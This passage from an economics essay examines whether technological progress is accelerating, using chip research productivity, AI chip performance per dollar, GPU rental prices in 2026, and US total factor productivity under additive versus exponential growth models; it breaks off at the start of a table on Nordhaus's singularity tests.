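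The exponential baseline also helps test Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth, in which a constant number of researchers sustains a constant percentage growth rate, and doubling the researchers doubles the rate. If the model applied to chips, 18 times the research effort would have raised growth from 35% to 630% a year, with transistor counts doubling every 40 days by 2014. No such acceleration occurred, though the data could have shown one. In a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues, Romer said Charles Jones was right that some kind of diminishing returns is needed.

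What's New Under the Sun explains why a constant number of researchers might be expected to sustain constant percentage growth. If a cook invents one recipe a year, each new recipe adds a smaller percentage to the stock. Growth models start from a similar assumption, but they apply it to research resources, which include equipment as well as people. Equipment improves as the economy grows, so the same number of cooks can invent more recipes each year. Under certain assumptions, this exactly offsets the growth of the stock, and percentage growth stays constant. For chips, better equipment offset much of the effect of the growing stock, but not all of it.

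Guzey and colleagues also object to the choice of technology, pointing out that an economist a century ago would have studied gears or relays and learned nothing about transistors. Research on any one product may run into diminishing returns while new products sustain overall progress, as Kurzweil's successive types of hardware are meant to do. Bloom and colleagues take this possibility seriously and rely on the economy-wide figure to answer it. Their answer depends heavily on TFP, which fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982 even as the number of transistors on Intel's processors rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The chip result is therefore good evidence about silicon chips but weaker evidence about future kinds of computing hardware.

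### How firm is the 18-fold figure?

Guzey and colleagues try to make the whole rise in effort disappear with four adjustments:

| Adjustment | Rise in effort that remains |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | 18-fold |
| Leave out R&D unrelated to semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Assume half of semiconductor research now serves other uses, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold |
| Assume the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas, because talent moved to software | None |
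| Assume ageing firms make researchers half as effective | Halved |

Only the first adjustment rests on chip-industry data, and it comes from Bloom and colleagues' own alternative estimates. The others are guesses that all shift the result in the same direction. Guzey and colleagues call the exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for a doubling stayed constant. Their argument about talent has some merit, since dividing by wages corrects for ability only if pay reflects it. Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, just 1.22 times the average for men with a four-year degree.

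The eightfold figure implies that research effort grew 4.8% a year and that φ is about 0.86, so even after the best-supported correction, percentage growth needed steadily more research. Reclassification alone would eliminate the original 18-fold rise only if the share of semiconductor research that serves transistor counts had fallen from 100% to about 5%, which What's New Under the Sun describes as hard to believe.

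Nintil checked whether one inefficient company was responsible. Intel dominates the spending data, and its R&D rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, compared with 2.4-fold at its rival AMD. AMD's processors then improved about sixfold on one speed test between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's improved by 50%. But AMD had stopped making its own chips, so much of the relevant research took place at TSMC. AMD may also have learned from Intel's earlier work.

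Nintil therefore looked only at TSMC and the equipment suppliers, whose business is to make transistors smaller. Their R&D spending rose 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015 and wages rose 1.9-fold, so effort rose 8.1-fold. Nintil notes that this matches Bloom and colleagues' narrower estimate, but the rise took 20 years instead of 43, so it was steeper. Part of it must reflect TSMC's growth from a small company into a large one that took over work from others. Dividing spending by consumer prices instead of wages gives about a tenfold rise, since Nintil says those prices rose 55.5%, so changing the deflator does not make research productivity look constant.

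### The cost of a factory

Factory costs are a second measure of effort, one that doesn't depend on who counts as a researcher. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. An advanced factory cost roughly $1–2 billion in the mid-1990s. In 2025 TSMC announced plans to spend $165 billion in Arizona on six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, which probably means more than $20 billion for each factory. Costs have risen partly because the machines that print the smallest circuits now cost more than $150 million each.

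Those figures imply a 10- to 20-fold rise in 30 years, far less than the 180-fold rise Rock's law predicts. After inflation, the rise is about 5- to 10-fold, or 5–8% a year, similar to the growth in research effort. The comparison is rough because a factory's cost also reflects its size. New factories process more wafers than old ones, and each wafer has 2.25 times the area of the mid-1990s standard, so the cost per unit of output has risen by less.

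Higher fixed costs have also reduced the number of companies making the most advanced chips, from about two dozen around 2001 to three now: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. A $20 billion factory pays off only if it sells an enormous number of chips. Further shrinking of transistors therefore depends on demand as well as physics, as Tuomi argued in 2002.

### More patents, less growth

Research productivity may be falling because researchers are finding fewer ideas or because the ideas are adding less to output. Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide figure cannot distinguish these causes because it relates researchers directly to TFP. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a US Census Bureau working paper by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), separates them by using patents as a count of ideas. The 2026 revision uses data on American private employers from 1977 to 2021.

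In Fort and colleagues' data, research spending roughly tripled, and patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. When a firm raised its R&D by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% by 2016. Earlier studies that found falling patents per dollar relied heavily on listed companies, whose share of patents dropped from 63% to 55%. Fort and colleagues also find falling patents per dollar when they look only at those companies.

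To check whether patents had become worse, Fort and colleagues counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both also rose per research dollar. Patents also remained linked to growth. When a firm's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. These are correlations, and firms that are growing for other reasons may also patent more. The growth that patents do not explain declined after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large companies keep their ideas from competitors.

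This challenges the economy-wide estimate much more than the one for chips, because the two papers define research productivity differently. Fort and colleagues divide the number of new ideas by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues divide the percentage growth rate by research effort. In the equation, new ideas per unit of effort equal k·A^φ, which rises with A whenever φ is above zero. With φ at 0.8, each researcher adds more transistors every year even as percentage growth gets harder to sustain. Rising patents per dollar are therefore consistent with the chip estimate of 0.8 but hard to reconcile with the economy-wide estimate of −2.

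The patent data are not evidence for Romer's φ of 1 either. If φ were 1, the patent stock's percentage growth rate would have risen in proportion to research spending, about threefold. Fort and colleagues report that this growth rate rose, with large swings, and they acknowledge that more patents each year need not mean faster percentage growth. Patents also miss inventions that firms keep secret. Transistor counts avoid most of these problems because they measure the technology directly rather than through sales, which market structure and regulation can also affect.

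## Performance per dollar of AI chips

Even if transistors stop getting cheaper, a chip can do more with each one. AI chips devote much of their area to multiplying large grids of numbers, which is most of the work in neural networks. This specialisation might have brought back the growth in performance per dollar that ordinary processors lost after 2005. In Nordhaus's data, computation per dollar grew by 44–57% a year between 1945 and 1975, and by 84–110% between 1985 and 2006.

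### Graphics processors, 2006–2021

AI researchers first used chips designed for video games. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets to get 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, divided each one's speed by its price, and fitted exponential trends. It used 32-bit speeds except in the last row of this table:

| GPUs included | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
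| All | 470 | 2.46 years (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| Used in AI research | 26 | 2.07 years (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| With a 16-bit speed | 91 | 2.30 years (1.69–3.62) | 35% |

Epoch AI estimates that GPU performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. The GPUs used in AI research seem to have improved faster. However, the older ones were average value for their time and the newer ones were among the best, so part of that gain probably came from laboratories choosing better-value cards.

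Up to 2021, GPU performance per dollar grew by 33% a year, slower than in any of Nordhaus's post-war decades except 1975–1985. Coyle and Hampton also found that GPU improvement slowed after 2015.

### Chips bought, 2023–2025

A more recent study by Epoch AI weights each chip by its sales. For every quarter from 2023 to 2025, it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ(units sold × operations per second × bits per number) ÷ Σ(units sold × price)

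across 24 AI chips, with spending in constant 2025 dollars. Multiplying by the number of bits stops shorter numbers from counting as faster hardware. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 16,000 trillion either way.

The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is a doubling time of 1.7 years, or between 1.4 and 2.3. But growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The averages below follow from Epoch AI's figures for each chip, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1:

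| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 | |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 | +3% |
| Q3 2024 | 0% | 1.03 | +6% |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 | +25% |
| Q1 2025 | 47% | 1.60 | +24% |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 | +22% |
| Q3 2025 | 72% | 2.27 | +16% |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 | +2% |

These twelve quarters contain only one large step in performance per dollar, so they can't show whether such steps are getting bigger or closer together. Growth was much faster in the second half of the period than in the first, but it had nearly stopped by the last quarter, when buyers had largely finished switching. A steady trend of 49% a year would look the same if it came in steps, one for each generation of chips.

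The interval of 36% to 66% may also be too narrow. Epoch AI calculated it by resampling the data, but neighbouring quarters are not independent because they contain mostly the same chips.

A longer comparison avoids some of these problems. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016. It delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that gives

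37^(1/9) = 1.49

or 49% a year again. The agreement suggests that the average for 2023–2025 was not a fluke, but two chips can't reveal a change in the growth rate.

Adding the H100, released in 2022, does little to show whether growth in performance per dollar sped up or slowed down, because moving two dates by a few months changes the answer. At its 2023 price, the H100 was about 13 times as cost-effective as the P100. If each chip is dated by its release, performance per dollar grew 48% a year up to the H100 and 44% a year afterwards. If the H100 and GB300 are dated by their first appearance in Epoch AI's sales table, it grew 45% a year and then 60%.

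The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about as fast as that of computers in 1945–1975, but more slowly than in 1985–2006. The comparison somewhat favors AI chips, because Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets, while Nordhaus's figures mostly reflect performance on real programs.

### Why the estimate rose from 37% to 49%

Epoch AI's estimate of the annual improvement in performance per dollar rose from around 30% in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) to 37% in a later report. The method also changed between the two estimates, so the increase does not necessarily mean that progress sped up.

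The earlier series followed leading data-centre chips. Epoch AI took the price of a complete server with eight GPUs, divided it by eight, and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index. The new series uses the price of the chip or module alone, covers all AI chips sold in a quarter, and adjusts for inflation with consumer prices. It also includes chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, priced at what they pay their manufacturing partners.

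The inflation adjustment probably explains no more than four of the twelve percentage points, since the new series grows by 45% a year without it. The rest must come from the choice of chips, the prices and the years covered, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. The new interval also includes 37%, though barely.

No newer measurement has replaced the 49% rate, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gives in its November 2026 update. The underlying series ends in 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the same month, reports that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, and that Blackwell continues this pattern. A forecaster who prefers the longer record would therefore use the lower rate.

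### Where the gain came from

Epoch AI's list of chip speeds by number format, together with the transistor counts in the previous section, allows a rough breakdown of the improvement from the P100 to the GB300:

| Source | Effect on performance per dollar |
|---|---|
| The V100 of 2017, which introduced tensor cores | × 6.3 |
| More transistors per die since the V100 | × 5.0 |
| A second die in the same package | × 2.0 |
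| More work from each transistor since the V100 | × 2.1 |
| Remainder, probably from the 4-bit format | × 1.5 |
| Higher price | ÷ 5.5 |
| Total | × 36 |

Tensor cores are circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step. The V100 performs 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its ordinary circuits and about 120 trillion in its tensor cores. This was a one-off change in design, and it contributed more than eight years of extra transistors per die. (A small part of the first row also comes from the V100's additional transistors.)

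AI chips restored rapid growth for neural networks, but work that can't use these circuits has gained very little. General-purpose 32-bit speed rose only about eightfold from the P100 to the GB300, while the price rose 5.5-fold. A dollar therefore buys about 1.5 times as much speed, a gain of less than 5% a year.

### Lower precision

The 37-fold gain mostly excludes the benefit of shorter numbers, because Epoch AI multiplies the operation count by the number of bits. Someone who could replace the P100's 16-bit numbers with 4-bit ones would get a further fourfold gain in operations, for a total of roughly 150 times as many per dollar. Growth over the nine years would then be about 74% a year instead of 49%.

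Some of the more impressive comparisons depend on how operations are counted. For example, according to Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. The H100 cost six times as much, so it would have to be about 100 times faster, but at 16 bits it is only 52 times faster. The figures fit if the comparison counts 8-bit operations on the H100 and 16-bit operations on the P100.

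Chips can process shorter numbers faster because multiplying them takes smaller circuits and storing them takes less memory. But after 4 bits, the length can be halved only twice more, and each halving reduces the number of possible values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256, a 4-bit number 16 and a 2-bit number only four. Epoch AI thinks chip designers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

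Some of the gain from 4-bit chips may reach users later, since Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to be widely adopted. After that, operations per dollar can grow only as fast as other hardware improvements allow.

### Memory and margins

The circuits that do the arithmetic are now a minor part of a chip's cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the logic dies, which contain these circuits, account for less than 15% of this Blackwell chip's production cost. The high-bandwidth memory that supplies them with data fast enough to keep them busy costs $2,900, and packaging, which joins the dies and memory together, costs another $1,100. Across Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, Epoch AI finds that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

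Memory adds to a chip's performance in ways that peak operations don't measure. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and the connections between chips. For companies that mainly run models, performance per dollar may therefore be growing faster than 49% a year.

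The seller's margin affects the price even more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia keeps about 80% of what it charges for a B200, so the price is about five times the production cost. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85%, which makes its price at least 6.7 times the production cost. If both estimates are right, the lower margin on the B200 alone raised performance per dollar by about a third over the H100.

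Margins also distort comparisons between companies. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the quarterly table's scale and Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.3, but Google's chip is priced near cost. If Nvidia's margin on the GB300 is also 80%, selling it at cost would raise its score to about 12.

### Dearer computing in 2026

AI companies' demand for memory exceeded supply in 2025. In December a Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimates that by early 2026 contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to reach four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled projects, which reduced the supply of computing further.

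Higher memory prices do not by themselves make AI chips much more expensive. If the price of the B200's memory doubled, the chip would cost $9,300 to make, and Nvidia could keep the chip's price near $32,000 by accepting a margin of 71% instead of 80%. Whether buyers pay more depends mainly on demand for chips.

Rental prices measure that demand more directly. A SemiAnalysis survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If new chips improve by about 49% a year and anyone can buy them, the rent on an old chip should fall by about a third each year, which would have put the H100 near $1.15 by October 2026. Instead, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74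 an Hour* (2026).

Rents for newer chips rose faster. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that the B200's rent on one marketplace index went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour for 28 November. That is about 3.5 times the H100's October rent, but the B200's peak 16-bit speed is only 2.2 times the H100's, so renters are evidently paying for more than peak speed.

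These measures don't form a single series, and they sometimes disagree about whether prices rose or fell. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on data from the firm Ornn, says H100 and B200 rents fell to 23% below their January level during the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis found rising contract prices. The Russian report puts the H100's rise from January to October at 54%, but Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35%, also from Ornn. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds a much smaller rise in posted prices for the group of chips that includes the H100, from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026.

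Renting a given AI chip nevertheless became more expensive in 2026 by nearly all of these measures. The cost of buying computation in 2026 is less certain because Epoch AI's series ends in 2025. The series also gives each chip except the H100 a single price for all quarters, so extending it to 2026 with the same method would miss any price rises for those chips.

Using AI could still become cheaper. AI services charge by the token, a fragment of text. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. She argued that cheaper tokens increased the use of AI and so pushed up GPU rental prices.

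Rental prices may also have begun to fall. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per GPU to between $10 and $12. The lower price is still at least twice what Tunguz reported for a B200 in April.

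## Total factor productivity

Each series so far follows one kind of technology. Total factor productivity (TFP) covers a whole economy, so if rapid progress in computing had made technology in general advance faster, TFP growth should have risen. In the United States, TFP growth has fallen since the mid-twentieth century. Two recent papers argue that economists were wrong to expect exponential growth.

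### Growth by subtraction

Economists calculate TFP growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the growth of capital and labour, each weighted by its share of costs:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) provides an example. In 2025 the output of American private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6%, their capital by 2.7% and their labour by 1.1%. Labour here means hours worked, adjusted for the age, education and sex of the workforce. The Bureau puts the growth of the two inputs together at 1.7%, which implies that α was about 0.375:

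0.375 × 2.7% + 0.625 × 1.1% = 1.7%

That leaves 0.9% for TFP, or 0.8% before rounding.

Labour productivity, or output per hour, rose by 2.2% in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points of that growth. Most of the rest came from workers having more capital, and a smaller part came from a more skilled workforce.

Because TFP is a remainder, it includes much besides technology. The Bureau lists economies of scale and the movement of resources between firms. TFP also includes changes in how hard firms run their factories and any errors in measuring output or inputs. It rose by 3.9% in 2021 and fell by 1.1% in 2022, even though businesses had not lost any know-how.

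TFP can also understate real progress or reflect it late. A firm that reorganises around new software pays for the work at once, but statisticians do not count most of the resulting know-how as output. Measured TFP is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high once the investment raises output. When a company buys a faster computer, statisticians treat it as more capital. Much of the benefit of cheaper computing therefore appears under capital, and only the improvement in making computers counts as TFP.

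### The American record

The official series begins in 1948. These averages come from the yearly index in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a table from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis:

| Period | TFP growth per year | Index points added per year (2017 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 1.9% | 1.14 |
| 1973–1995 | 0.3% | 0.24 |
| 1995–2005 | 1.5% | 1.32 |
| 2005–2019 | 0.5% | 0.52 |
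| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 1.08 |

Fast growth began before 1948. In a series that starts in 1890, TFP grew by about 1.3% a year until the early 1930s and then by more than 2% a year until about 1970. The economic historian Alexander Field calls 1929–1941 the most technologically progressive period of its length in American history. Electric power and the internal combustion engine were decades old by then, but industry was only beginning to use them on a large scale.

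The slowdown after 1973 coincided with the spread of computers. Growth revived around 1995, but the revival lasted only about ten years.

TFP has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, though the latest figures are mixed. The Bureau reports growth of 1.5% in 2024 and, provisionally, 0.8% in 2025. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, TFP grew by 1.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, but all of that growth came from firms using their workers and machines more intensively. Adjusted for this, TFP fell by 0.4%.

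Labour productivity grew by 2.5% a year between early 2023 and mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026), compared with 1.5% in 2005–2022 and 3.3% in 1996–2004. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 2.1% for the year to the third quarter. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) attributes the gains so far to better tools for workers, because TFP has not improved comparably.

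That may change. Heavy investment in information technology from the 1970s to the 1990s also failed to raise efficiency at first (Fortune, 2026), and the San Francisco Fed (2026) sees a resemblance to the mixed signals before the 1990s surge. Three years of data are too few to distinguish the start of another surge from a temporary improvement.

### A straight line instead of an exponential

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that TFP growth is additive, not exponential, so the slowdown after 1973 does not need the explanation that economists usually look for. He sets American TFP to 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. The growth rate therefore falls from 2.5% at the start to 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP is 2, and to 1% after 60 years, when TFP is 2.5.

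When TFP grows additively, incomes rise by larger and larger amounts, even though their percentage growth rate tends towards zero. Higher TFP makes investment more profitable, so firms add capital, and with α at 0.3 output per hour ends up proportional to A^1.43, where A is TFP. If TFP goes from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour goes from 1 to 2.7 to 4.8.

Philippon's series includes gains from education, which the official one removes. The official series is therefore a useful independent check, and it also runs up to 2025. A straight line and an exponential fitted to its values for 1948–1983 give these forecasts:

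| | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential forecast | 139 | 152 |
| Straight-line forecast | 114 | 120 |
| Actual index | 102 | 108 |

The exponential forecast is 40% too high by 2025. The linear forecast is clearly better but still 10% too high, so official TFP has grown more slowly than even an additive model would predict. Philippon found a similar shortfall in another series that excludes education.

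The gains have also varied from decade to decade. In the worked example, growth averages about 1.3% a year in 1973–1995 and 1.1% in 1995–2005, but the official figures are 0.3% and 1.5%. The additive model describes the long decline in percentage growth but not the slump after 1973 or the revival after 1995.

### Scoring the forecasts

Jones, Philippon and a third economist tested the two models more formally in 2026. They used American data for 1890–2022, excluding the war years 1942–1946, and let each model's trend drift from year to year. A model's score in the rolling ten-year forecasts from the first section is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

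The additive model's total score minus the exponential model's total gives its lead, S. Jones and colleagues turn this lead into a weight on the additive model:

weight = 0.1·e^(0.25·S) ÷ (0.1·e^(0.25·S) + 0.9)

The 0.9 is the prior probability of the exponential model. The factor of 0.25 makes the weight respond less sharply to the scores. With these numbers, the additive model needs a score lead of about 9 to reach a weight of 50% and about 21 to reach 95%.

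Its weight stayed near 0.1 until the 1970s, then rose to almost 1 and remained there except for a short dip in the 2000s. In a simpler comparison, its mean squared error was 0.068, less than half the exponential model's 0.158.

The data from before 1960 provide little basis for choosing between the two models. Growth was slow before the First World War, so the models gave similar forecasts, and faster growth in the 1930s made the series curve upwards as an exponential would. When Jones and colleagues used only the 1909–1949 data available to Robert Solow for his pioneering 1957 work on TFP, the weights hardly moved from their starting values, so Solow's choice of an exponential was reasonable at the time.

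The damping factor is a sensible precaution. Jones and colleagues introduce it because neither model is exactly right and because the usual assumption about random errors makes the results look too certain. It is also sensible because ten-year forecasts made in consecutive years overlap by nine years, so a single slowdown counts against the exponential model repeatedly.

A sceptic might also say that additive growth should be compared with an exponential whose growth rate dropped around 1973. Over ten years at 1.5% growth, a line and an exponential differ by only about 1%. Much of the additive model's advantage must therefore come from its percentage growth rate falling automatically, while the exponential model's estimated rate falls only as new data arrive. Jones and colleagues answer this by allowing trend breaks in both models, and in one version they give the exponential two breaks and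 the additive model only one. The additive model still ends with a weight near 1. This weakens the objection, but most of the evidence still comes from a few large changes in one country's growth rate.

### How long one has to wait

The ten-year wait in the first section's example comes from a general formula that Jones and colleagues offer:

t ≥ √(2nσ) ÷ g

Here t is the number of years, σ is the measurement error, n is the number of measurement errors by which the two forecasts must differ, and g is the initial growth rate. At 1% growth, which is closer to the present rate than the 2% in the example, the time needed to tell the forecasts apart doubles to 20 years.

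The formula assumes that a bad year has no lasting effect on TFP. The revised version of *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) treats yearly fluctuations of about 1.2% as permanent shifts in the level of TFP, which fits the data better. After t years, these shifts add up to a typical size of about 1.2% × √t. To tell the two laws apart, the gap between them, roughly (gt)²/2, must then reach twice that size. This takes about 25 years at 2% growth and about 41 years at the post-war average of 1.36%, even for an analyst who knows the initial growth rate.

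Philippon's simulations also suggest that ten years is far too short. He generated 5,000 artificial histories of exponential growth, each 73 years long, and the additive model forecast better in about a quarter of them. Its advantage was as large as in the real data in only about 2% of the histories, or 4% of those in which growth slowed by chance. This is good evidence against an exponential with one constant average growth rate, but the simulations do not cover an exponential with a trend break.

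### Other countries and professional forecasters

Philippon repeated the comparison for 23 countries, mostly rich ones, and found that the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were on average 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. The additive model forecast better in every country. In the 2026 draft, it forecasts better in 22 of the 23, and the exponential model's errors are nearly 80% larger in the median country. The draft's text identifies the exception as Ireland, but its results table shows Greece.

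These 23 tests are not independent, because much of Europe, as well as Japan, spent the decades after 1945 catching up with American technology. Growth by imitation slows as the gap closes, however the technological frontier itself advances. The yearly gains in these economies were not constant either. In units of American TFP in 1947, the euro area's TFP rose by 0.037 a year up to 1990 and by 0.016 a year afterwards, while Japan's yearly gain fell from 0.029 to 0.012.

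Taiwan's TFP is harder to reconcile with exponential growth. It rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, enough to distinguish clearly between linear and exponential growth, and it followed a nearly straight line. Korea's TFP did much the same. The evidence from China is ambiguous because its TFP stagnated until about 1980, then grew quickly, and its growth sped up again between 2000 and 2010.

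Jones and colleagues also compared the additive model with professional forecasts. They took ten-year forecasts of labour productivity from a regular survey of forecasters since 1992 and projections by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, and converted both into forecasts of TFP. The survey forecasts closely matched the additive model, as did the Council's until it turned optimistic in 2017–2021. The additive model predicted TFP better than the forecasters did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

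This shows that forecasters expected modest growth, but it barely shows that they expected linear growth. At 1% growth a year, linear and exponential growth differ by only half a percent after ten years, so a forecaster who assumed exponential growth at a suitably low rate would have given almost the same answer.

### What the additive claim leaves open

Whether TFP grows linearly also depends on how economists write the production function. Technology can multiply the contribution of labour alone instead of all output. The technology term is then A^(1/(1−α)), which curves upwards if A grows linearly. Philippon tried several versions on post-war American data. TFP was close to linear when he included education, and the labour-only version was close to linear when he left education out. He prefers the first, partly because it suits the long international dataset. Percentage growth declined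 in every version, so that finding is more secure than the finding that growth is linear.

Errors in measuring capital are less of a problem. If they had produced the straight line, the additive model should do badly on output per hour, which doesn't require any estimate of capital. But when Philippon fitted both models to data up to 1983, the additive one also predicted later output per hour better.

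Jones and colleagues infer that φ, the exponent that relates the size of new gains to the level of technology, is close to zero for the economy as a whole, but this follows only if effective research effort stayed constant. Effort has risen enormously, so constant gains require either a φ well below zero or almost no benefit from additional researchers. Philippon acknowledges that his model does not explain falling research productivity.

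Philippon argues that exponential growth is implausible. If the boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier, American TFP today would be 58% higher under exponential growth, and output per hour would be about double. Under additive growth, TFP would be 10% higher and output per hour about 15% higher. Philippon finds the exponential result incredible because it means that bringing electrification forward by two decades would now be worth more than $20 trillion a year.

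Jones and colleagues claim that a straight line is a useful approximation. They say they can reject the strong upward curve of an exponential, but not models with weaker curvature. If research effort is constant, φ in the equation from the first section could therefore be somewhat above zero.

The claim also narrowed during 2026. The abstract of the February draft reports strong evidence "across countries and time periods" that TFP growth is additive. The version that Jones and colleagues published through the National Bureau of Economic Research in July reports strong evidence for the United States, where it describes growth as "conditionally additive", meaning that the next expected gain does not scale with the current level of TFP, though the trend may shift. Its abstract describes international data only as consistent with the additive model and not with the exponential one.

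### Steps in 1650, 1830 and 1930

The yearly gain in TFP has not been constant over centuries. For the period before 1890 Philippon uses British income per person as a rough guide to TFP, and he finds breaks around 1650 and 1830. American data add another around 1930. In the table, each country's TFP is 1 in 1890:

| Era | Gain per year | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
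| Britain, 1650–1830 | 0.0014 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| Britain, 1830–1914 | 0.0058 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| United States, 1890–1933 | 0.017 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| United States, 1933–2019 | 0.07 | 4.0% | 0.9% |

The last row uses the gain estimated in the 2026 paper. Philippon's 2022 figure of 0.057 cannot be right for the whole period, because TFP would then have reached only 6.7 by 2019, and he puts it at about 8.

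Growth slows within each era and jumps at the start of the next. Philippon links the jumps to general purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that many industries can build on. He estimates the chance of a new jump at 0.5–1% a year based on how often they have occurred, which works out to 14–26% over 30 years. This estimate rests on only three jumps, and the earliest is doubtful because Britons may have worked longer hours after 1650, which would have raised income per person without better technology.

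A forecaster would not have recognised these jumps quickly. Philippon thinks a statistician living through the break of 1830 would have noticed it only around 1850. A lack of acceleration in TFP today is therefore weak evidence about whether a new era has begun in the past few years.

### World output over millennia

Several researchers have found acceleration over much longer periods. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer showed that for most of human history the growth rate of world population rose roughly in proportion to population, which means that population grew along a roughly hyperbolic curve. He argued that before modern times better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas, so he used population as a proxy for technology.

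In 2000, Robin Hanson fitted a sequence of exponentials to two million years of world output, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson suggested that another growth phase might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BCE. In the model's median projection, output became infinite in 2047.

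None of these laws predicted the slowdown in growth after about 1960. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and then fell, which Kremer's model allows for if families choose to have fewer children as they get richer. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. If output had followed a smooth hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047, its growth rate would have risen 2.6-fold between 1965 and 2015, to about 13%. Roodman's model includes random shocks that can account for a shortfall, but he acknowledged that recent growth had been slow by the model's standards.

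Estimates of ancient output are mostly guesses based on population, so the oldest data reveal little about the exact shape of the curve. Growth is certainly far faster now than it was in 1500. Hanson's sequence and Philippon's eras both explain this with rare jumps and, unlike a hyperbola, are compatible with sixty years of slower growth.

### Nordhaus's tests for a growth explosion

In 2021 Nordhaus published *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, in which he asked whether computing was about to cause explosive economic growth. The answer depends on how easily cheap information can replace other things. If firms and consumers can readily substitute it for labour and ordinary goods, the information sector takes over more and more of the economy, and overall growth rises towards that sector's own rapid rate. Nordhaus worked out which trends would have to be visible beforehand:

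| Trend before an explosion | Nordhaus's finding | Newer American data |
|---|---|---|
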